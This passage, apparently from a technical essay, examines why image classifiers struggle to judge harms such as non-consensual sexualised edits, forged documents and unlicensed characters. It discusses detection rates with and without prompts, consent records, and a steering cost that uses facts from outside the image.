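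This also limits measurement of the Grok images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing, mostly women, in 53% of them. Like the earlier counts, this figure cannot be used to tell how many of the people had consented.

Other harms also depend on facts outside the image. *T2ISafety* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, lists public figures, personal identification documents and intellectual property among its privacy categories. A classifier may recognise a passport or a cartoon character, but the image doesn't show whether the passport is genuine or whether the user has a licence for the character.

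The user's prompt can supply some of the missing information. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the safety model Llama Guard 4 detected 14.6% of the harmful images from the image alone and 43.0% when it also had the prompt, with no false alarms in either case. But every prompt in that benchmark was written to express a clear harmful purpose. A user who concealed that purpose would give the detector less information.

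For edited photographs, the most useful evidence of harm may be the uploaded picture and the requested change. A provider can refuse to sexualise any uploaded photo of a person unless it has evidence of that person's consent. This rule would block some legitimate edits, but the provider wouldn't need to score the finished image for harm.

A steering cost can also use information from outside the image. If $z$ stands for facts such as the uploaded photo and a record of consent, the cost becomes $\Phi(x_0,z)$. This cost could be high when an image is intimate, resembles the person in the upload and has no recorded consent. Because $z$ stays fixed during sampling, the steering methods work as before.

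Software can estimate nudity and likeness, but consent has to come from the person depicted. A provider would need to verify who gave it, which uses it covers and whether the person has withdrawn it. Matching faces against a register of people who object would help some of them, but it would require a sensitive database and miss anyone who had not signed up. Someone running an open-weight model could enter a false record of consent.

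Even a complete record made when an image is generated cannot show how somebody will use it later. A fake bank statement made as a film prop may be used in a fraud a month later. By then, only a person or organisation that sees the image in use, such as the bank or the platform hosting it, can tell whether it is a prop or part of a fraud.
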